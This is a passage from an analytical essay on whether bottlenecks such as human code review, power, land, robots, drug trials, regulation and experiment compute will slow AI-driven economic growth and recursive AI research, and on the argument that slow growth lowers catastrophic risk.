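Software is a good place to look for a bottleneck in human checking, because AI already writes much of the code and detailed records show what happens to it. Programmers save each set of changes as a "commit". They group commits into a "pull request" for colleagues to review before the changes go into the main program. From time to time the team packages the program as a release for users.

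In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to study three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. They compared each person who adopted a tool with someone who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

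| Measure of output | Multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rise by 180 percent, but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If AI's part accounts for half the cost of a stage, then at this σ even infinitely productive AI raises that stage's output by only 26 percent, unless people put in more effort.

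Some of the drop may have other causes. AI tends to write long code, so the first row probably exaggerates the gain. Many teams also release software on a schedule, so each release could contain more without the number of releases rising. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies write for themselves.

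They also looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps have become more common since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them. People also have limited time for using apps, and faster programming doesn't increase it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

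AI may not account for all of that. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output per developer by 46 percent at April 2026 levels of use. Simpler estimates, which assume a one-time change in output at adoption, range from about 14 to 42 percent. Developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the company was close to an ideal case, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In projects begun before 2022, the gain was about 12 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

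Reviewers could not keep up, because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Since the total had tripled, the number of pull requests with no human reviewer rose roughly ninefold. Even so, people left written comments on about two thirds more pull requests than before.

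This is fairly good evidence that AI review can relax the limit on how much code a company ships, but weaker evidence that the checking is as good. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes did not rise, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

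For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 usable survey responses in July and August 2026. Their results are less encouraging about AI review, because developers who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. AI review could still help, since the most overloaded developers may be the most likely to try it. Of those asked, 71 percent agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 56 percent agreed that they now spend more effort checking whether a change addresses the right problem.

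So some human work moves from finding errors to deciding what the software should do. This kind of coordination may be harder to automate, partly because much of the relevant knowledge has never been written down. But it is still cognitive work, so an AI that could do all cognitive work could do it. Whether people will let it is a separate question, and organizations already differ on human review of code. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", while the Debian software project's guidelines require human review of every pull request.

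### Power, chips, land and robots

AI itself uses scarce physical inputs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. The company had little reason to economise, because $856 a month is small next to a programmer's salary. But if many firms behave this way, demand for compute can grow much faster than output. AI companies also need compute for their own experiments.

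More compute requires more electricity. Data centres of all kinds used roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Suppose an AI system that could replace one worker needed a kilowatt, about what a high-end AI chip draws. A billion such systems would need a terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity generation. Nobody knows the figure per worker, and better algorithms could reduce it greatly.

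Construction also takes time. A large data centre may take a year or two to build, a memory chip factory two to four years, and a major power line in the United States around ten, much of it spent getting permits. Memory chips were already scarce in late 2025, and their prices rose steeply as AI companies bought up supply.

These lead times delay growth but don't cap it permanently, since people can build a hundred power stations at once. But someone has to order them early. If the economy grows 30 percent a year, a power company that needs five years to build a station would have to plan today for an economy 3.7 times the present size. Few investors will do that before they see the growth, and without the power the growth will be slower. AI could help with design and permits, and firms can pay extra for quicker but less efficient sources of power, so the delays would probably shrink but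 not disappear.

Land is a harder limit because people can make hardly any more of it, and workers and machines no longer needed elsewhere cannot be turned into land. The formula for infinitely productive tasks therefore applies, with land as the fixed input. If land receives 5 percent of all income and everything else becomes infinitely plentiful, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5. At 30 percent annual growth, output would reach the lower limit in about five years and the higher one in about eleven. The true σ for land may well be higher over long periods, since people can build upward and grow more food per hectare, but nobody has observed an economy in conditions like these.

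FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris as saying that the world doesn't have enough of the resources we now use to produce 30 times as much GDP. Morris was talking about a century of ordinary growth at 3.5 percent a year, so he expects people to have to switch to other resources even without an AI boom. If growth were 30 percent a year, they would have about 13 years to switch.

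Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that automating every remote job would still leave the work that requires physical action, and that the case for explosive growth becomes vaguer about that work. People who predict such growth generally assume that progress in cognitive work will carry over to the physical world. It might, but a robot would need a suitable body as well as a plan to wire an old house or lift a frail patient, and the fixed arms in car factories cannot do either.

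Even with the right design, building enough robots would take years. Factories worldwide installed about half a million industrial robots in 2024. If production of general-purpose robots started at that rate and doubled every year, the total would reach a billion after about 11 years. With growth of 30 percent a year, it would take about 24 years. Converting existing factories could speed this up a lot, since the world already makes about 90 million vehicles a year. Robots that helped build robot factories would speed it up further, but only once there were enough of them.

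### Drug trials and other waits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects them to still be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and physical laws. This is close to Cowen's view that other inputs become the limit once intelligence is plentiful. But Amodei thinks AI will find ways around most of these limits over time, for instance by developing experiments on cells to find out what we now have to learn from live animals.

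Developing a drug involves nearly all of them. In the United States, after work in the laboratory and on animals, a new drug usually goes through these stages:

| Stage | Usual length | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, tens of volunteers | Several months | Safety and dose |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Early signs that it works, side effects |
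| Phase 3, hundreds to thousands of patients | One to four years | Whether it works well enough to justify the risks |
| Review by the regulator, the FDA | About a year, or eight months with priority | Approval |

Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory and animal work and six years for everything in the table. An AI that did the first part instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. It could also find suitable patients sooner, write the application in a day and help the FDA read it, but it could not make a slow disease progress faster.

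AI might do more by choosing better drugs. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If half did, the same trials would deliver five times as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. Companies could also test many more drugs at once, if they could find enough patients. So each drug may still take a long time to reach the market while the number of new drugs each year rises steeply.

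Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, which makes their effects hard to detect. The statistics support him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's benefit, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the usual spread between patients. That is 1,600 patients per group if d is 0.1, and 64 if d is 0.5. Amodei's example of an excellent product is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which took nine months to approve. He expects drugs that work this well to take about a year from start to finish.

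That looks optimistic as a general rule. A very effective drug can still have rare side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people. The COVID trials were also quick because so many people were catching the disease that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's might take years to show any benefit. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes for biological markers that show early whether a treatment works. But researchers have to check such markers against what eventually happens to patients, which also takes time.

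Amodei's broader forecast, which he describes as a guess, is that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. He cites CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see how to use it. This is good evidence that some discoveries come late because nobody has had the idea, but it doesn't show how many others are held up by long experiments.

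He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments can't begin until others finish. Ten six-month experiments that must be done in sequence take five years, however many laboratories and geniuses are available. AI can shorten the sequence only by making some steps unnecessary or replacing them with quicker ones.

### Radiologists, regulators and insurers

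In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would soon read medical images better than they could. Software now outperforms radiologists on many benchmarks. But Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

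Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study in three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching, among other things. If AI read every image instantly and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many scans. Hospitals would need 36 percent fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, but the number of scans might rise. After hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, scans became faster, and the number per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. A rise of that size would keep all the radiologists employed.

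The result would be very different for someone who reads scans at home all day, as many radiologists now do. If reading takes 90 percent of her time and AI makes it instant, she can handle ten times as many scans, but demand is unlikely to rise tenfold. Her job also lasts only while people are needed for the other tasks.

Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection tools can slow doctors down because doctors have to work out which findings are real. Keeping a doctor in charge does not guarantee better results. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast screening specialists who used an early computer aid found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same images without it found 68 percent. Many of the doctors with the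 aid apparently assumed that an image without a warning was clean.

Law also keeps radiologists employed. The FDA, the American medical regulator, sets a much higher standard for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, and one insurer has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". An insurer might prefer a doctor who makes more errors than the software, because one fault in a widely used program could harm thousands of patients at once.

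These rules are choices, unlike the length of a pregnancy. The maker of IDx-DR, which screens diabetics for eye disease without a doctor, offers to cover damages when clinics use it as directed. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which can speed up approval but is not itself an approval, to software that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports a larger step in Europe, where the company Vara is said to have received certification in September for software that reports on normal breast scans without a radiologist.

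People disagree about how much the law is holding back. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes this claim and rejects it, arguing that the technology isn't ready. The FDA's list contained 1,430 authorisations of AI medical devices by the end of 2025, more than three quarters of them in radiology. These figures don't settle the disagreement because, as GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) acknowledges, an authorisation doesn't show that anyone uses the device.

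If AI became clearly safer and cheaper than radiologists, the pressure to change the rules would grow, and a country that refused could lose patients to other countries. But people who profit from a rule often defend it successfully. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research showing that market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate. It also describes a study of four decades of American company data, in which firms turned research spending into ideas, and ideas into growth, about as well as ever. Something else was slowing all firms down. EIG suggests the causes were a slower spread of ideas between companies, an ageing population, and regulation. AI workers would directly offset the shortage of young people, but they would do less about a dominant company that keeps its rivals out.

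### Work that buyers want done by people

Moll and Imas include "relational goods", services in which customers pay partly for contact with another person, among the things that could keep growth down. A machine cannot remove this bottleneck by getting better at the task. For example, an audience might still want to see a human violinist even if a robot could play perfectly.

The effect on growth depends on σ between these services and everything else. Suppose people spend 20 percent of their money on human services, whose quantity never changes, and 80 percent on machine-made goods, whose quantity grows by 30 percent a year. With σ at 0.5, spending shifts toward the human services as the other goods become cheap:

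| Year | Machine-made goods (start = 1) | Their share of spending | Approximate growth in total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 24% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 52% | 16% |
| 10 | 14 | 22% | 7% |
| 20 | 190 | 2% | 0.6% |

After 20 years, measured consumption has almost stopped growing, even though factory output is still growing by 30 percent a year. Machines can keep making more goods, but people's preferences limit the value consumers get from the extra goods, so cost disease occurs without a physical bottleneck.

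The table leaves out investment. GDP also counts new robots, power stations and data centres, so if their owners keep spending most of their income on more machines, measured GDP can grow quickly even after consumers have lost interest in buying more. Some human services may also matter too little to slow growth. Restrepo calls this work supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing without it. But a legal requirement for a person to approve every new factory could slow growth, since it would limit how many machines the economy could build.

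It isn't clear how strong the preference for human services will be. Most of the music people hear is recorded, although live concerts have survived. Many patients might choose a human nurse if a robot were the same price, but choose the robot if it were a tenth of the price, and cost disease will make human services steadily more expensive relative to the alternatives. The preference slows growth most if people keep paying for human services even when they are much more expensive.

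### An AI able to do any human task

If AI and robots could do every human task cheaply, the 64 percent of a radiologist's time that goes on other work would no longer protect the job. Machines could also do the checking that now needs a human. People might still insist on human checking because they don't trust the machines, which could be sensible when a system's errors are hard to spot. That would limit output as a law does, for as long as people kept insisting on it.

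Each drug or experiment would still involve waiting, but this would do little to stop an economy from building more of what it already knows how to make. Shortages of power, chips and robots would limit growth at first, because even very capable machines need time to build factories and more machines. Land and some raw materials could remain scarce indefinitely. Legal limits would last as long as governments could enforce them, and Amodei assumes here that the AI wants to respect them.

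Several of these bottlenecks would probably last ten years but not fifty. Moll and Imas say they are arguing only about the next 10 to 15 years, so a decade of delay in building power lines and robot factories could be enough to prove them right. Such a delay would not refute Restrepo, whose result concerns what happens once there is enough compute, however long that takes.

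## Whether bottlenecks also slow AI research

Suppose AI research makes up a small part of the American economy, half of 1 percent of output. If AI made that research infinitely productive, and everyone it displaced moved immediately into equally useful work, the direct gain in output would be only about 0.7 percent at σ = 0.3. But the resulting AI systems could be years ahead of what anyone had planned for. Output would rise further only as people put those systems to work, which would have to wait for drug trials, power lines and new rules. Anyone judging the dangers of AI therefore needs to know whether bottlenecks also slow AI research, and can't learn this from growth figures.

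AI's capabilities have already advanced somewhat faster than its effect on economic output. In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. But American employment had hardly changed, productivity growth was decent but unremarkable, and long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier.

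The gap could widen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. AI needs only narrow capabilities to speed up AI research. It might improve very quickly at coding, mathematics and algorithm design, where a computer can check the answer, and much more slowly at messier work.

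### How AI research could feed on itself

Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI able to do AI research could speed up its own progress without new hardware. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 9,000 AI systems that are just as good. If the laboratory doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, the same chips can run 18,000 AI researchers, and the workforce grows from 10,000 to 19,000 with no hiring.

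Good ideas may become harder to find, which would weaken this loop. Research also needs compute for experiments, because testing a new method requires training a model. If the number of chips stays the same, 19,000 researchers have to share the chips that 10,000 shared before.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both problems into one equation:

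Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and Ȧ is how fast it improves. K is the compute available for experiments, L is the work of human and AI researchers together, and F is the CES function, with σ now measuring how easily researchers and compute replace each other. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while θ is a constant. Whitfill and Wu then ask when the quality of algorithms would run away while the number of chips stays fixed. With γ as the weight on compute, the answer depends on σ:

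| σ between researchers and compute | Condition for runaway progress |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, progress runs away when σ is above 1, because φ + λ is 1.2. With the same values, progress slows down when σ is exactly 1, because φ + λγ is 0.85. When σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually add nothing, so progress can run away only if φ is above 1. A fixed team of humans would then be enough to set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

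Even with σ below 1, research could still see a large one-time increase in speed. With compute fixed and an unlimited supply of AI researchers, research effort can rise by a factor of at most (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)), where γ is the weight on compute. The table uses cost shares as the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

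| σ | Maximum rise in research effort if labour is half of costs | If labour is a third of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.3 | × 1.2 |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 1.5 |
| 0.7 | × 5 | × 2.6 |
| 0.8 | × 16 | × 5 |
| 0.9 | × 512 | × 38 |

So a σ below 1 could mean that AI researchers barely speed up progress, or that they do several centuries of work in a year. Duplicated effort would reduce these speedups. If λ is 0.5, for example, a sixteenfold rise in effort makes progress only four times as fast.

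The limits also assume that cost shares measure how much another researcher or another chip would add today. A laboratory with all of today's chips and a single slow researcher would benefit enormously from hiring, yet with equal weights and σ at 0.5, the formula would allow its progress only to double, however many people it hired. If AI companies are short of good researchers relative to their compute, the true ceiling is higher than the table suggests.

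### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies had responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies reacted by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The equation they estimate is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and compute prices from chip rental rates. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and similar sources.

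This gives a σ of 2.58, so a shortage of compute would not prevent runaway progress. But a researcher at a leading company may need to run experiments nearly as large as its biggest models. If those models take ten times as much compute to train, the same research chips can run only a tenth as many full-size experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ again with the number of these experiments as the second input, and got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, so they read the result as roughly zero, which would make compute a hard bottleneck.

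| Sample or method | σ between researchers and raw compute | σ between researchers and full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The columns differ because the left one uses the price of a single calculation and the right one uses the price of a full-size experiment. In both, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on people. The price of a calculation fell, so in the left column companies shifted spending toward what had become cheaper, as they would if σ were above 1. The price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, so in the right column they shifted spending toward what had become more expensive,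 as they would if σ were below 1.

Whitfill and Wu call the results in each column qualitatively similar, but the left column includes an estimate of 0.89, which is below 1 and would by itself reverse the conclusion about runaway progress.

The right column has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so the data contain no variation in the input whose substitutability the column is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio of one to three is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training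 runs only 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

These estimates are too weak to change anyone's view much. An AI company could produce much better evidence by randomly varying how much staff and compute its teams get and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment, as well as the cheaper option of asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

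### Ways around the bottlenecks

Compute is only one possible bottleneck in research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on any field, from cancer drugs to software, depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the strictest case, where a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI that does a share s of the work a times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of

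1 / (1 − s + s/a)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 2. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast, research goes 5.3 times as fast. As in the wider economy, it soon helps more for AI to take on new tasks than to get faster at the ones it already does. Benjamin Jones calls the value of further improvement the "marginal returns to intelligence".

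AI research may itself shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by letting better technology both reduce that share and increase the research that AI does per unit of compute. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another in the model, but the human bottleneck can fade as AI learns to do more of them. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot show whether that compute would become the next limit.

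In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought labels a rough note, Tom Davidson considers the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to rapid self-improvement, but it has not persuaded him that progress must stay slow. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 percent that better software alone would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about 20 percent that it would squeeze more than ten years into one. Both forecasts assume that AI has already taken over AI research, and they rest on judgment as well as modelling.

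AI researchers could save compute by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time improvement of this kind doesn't change the conditions for runaway progress. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments, but at some point a small model may not behave like a large one.

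Compute could limit progress in a second way, even if experiments required none. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past algorithmic progress helped mainly in very large training runs. They illustrate an extreme case with C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. If A is already as large as T, better algorithms don't increase capability until training compute grows. High-quality data could also run short, although AI may be able to help produce it.

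Unlike land, these inputs can all grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable systems bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. A company short of compute for experiments would therefore still speed up its research as its new data centres opened, but only as fast as it could finance and power them.

### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

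Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if companies add no more people or compute. It requires

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They set the last term at 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and ECI scores, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

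They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent per point. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8, the newer model used in the comparison, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

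That calculation is rough and could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and if that is a third of the total research input, the gain in research effort is closer to 3 percent per point. On the other hand, AI's usefulness has been increasing, and if the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, staff productivity rose by 19 percent per point. The threshold could also be about 7 percent instead of 15, because one estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With all three changes, the gain is about 6 percent against a threshold of 7. Cunningham and colleagues have good grounds for saying the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but their estimate of how far it falls short is weakly supported.

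Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Smith's blog. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### What the companies and METR report

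In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam argues that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process, and he saw no sign that AI progress as a whole had accelerated. While the automated share is limited, Benjamin Jones's framework would lead one to expect this kind of intern, which finishes small tasks but needs a person to choose and connect them.

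Anthropic reported a larger role for AI, saying in September that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research work. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, so the share of work that AI leads is evidently a poor guide to how much it speeds up the company's overall progress.

Newer evidence suggests that the pace has since nearly doubled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's wider range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a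 la IA* (2026).

The difference from the earlier figures comes partly from timing and partly from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7. METR also included models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who looked only at public models, as Naam had to, could reasonably see little or no acceleration.

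METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of it. People mostly do the research with AI as an assistant, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

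METR's central figure, if right, is also evidence about σ. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and both raise ECI scores. If compute kept growing at the same rate while the total pace rose 1.9-fold, algorithmic progress must have become roughly three times as fast. Even if AI caused only 80 percent of the increase, its effect would exceed the twofold limit for σ = 0.5 in the earlier table. Either σ is higher, or researchers had been scarcer than their share of costs suggests. But at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, algorithmic progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast, which is within that limit.

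Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic invited METR in but removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

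Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers very little weight because people spent little effort on them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. The gap between a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could come from bottlenecks, exaggeration or both.

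Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, as Smith summarises them, accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because computers can check the results. He points out that AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous mathematical problems within about three years. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. If experiments are the bottleneck, however, automated researchers would spend most of that extra capacity waiting for experiments or planning them better.

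METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the analysis supporting the conclusion from the published report. Smith doubts that the answer matters as much as people think, because he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if progress only continues at its present rate.

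## The argument from slow growth to lower catastrophic risk

The argument from slow growth to safety has three premises:

1. Bottlenecks and slow adoption will make AI change the economy gradually.
2. AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe only about as fast as it changes the economy.
3. People notice dangers that grow gradually and deal with them in time.

Someone who accepts all three should conclude that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the economics of bottlenecks bears mainly on the first, so a person could accept every forecast of low growth and still think AI is very dangerous.

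A more modest conclusion is that AI is less dangerous than it would be if growth exploded. This is easier to defend, but we can't tell from it how worried to be, because it would be true even if slow growth cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10.

### Who draws the conclusion

Economists who expect gradual change mostly leave readers to draw the conclusion about safety. Cowen does not mention catastrophe in any of his nine points supporting a slow take-off. On Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor reports Jones's reasons for expecting modest growth but leaves out Jones's warning that bottlenecks may bring some harms sooner. Ramani and Wang, however, drew the conclusion themselves in 2023.

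Pablo Balsinde, the PhD student who wrote Markus' Academy's summary of Jones and Tonetti's Princeton talk, comes close to making this argument. He reports a 75-year delay before explosive growth and adds that humanity "may have time" to solve several problems, including AI's existential risks, which is weaker than saying people will solve them. The 75-year estimate also depends on automation continuing at its historical pace, and growth speeds up much sooner in Jones and Tonetti's other simulation.

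The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it also counts as normal technologies despite their enormous effects. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's impacts will unfold over decades and that existing institutions can keep humans in control. They still take catastrophic risk seriously enough to propose a policy of resilience, meaning that societies should be able to withstand harm and recover from it. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

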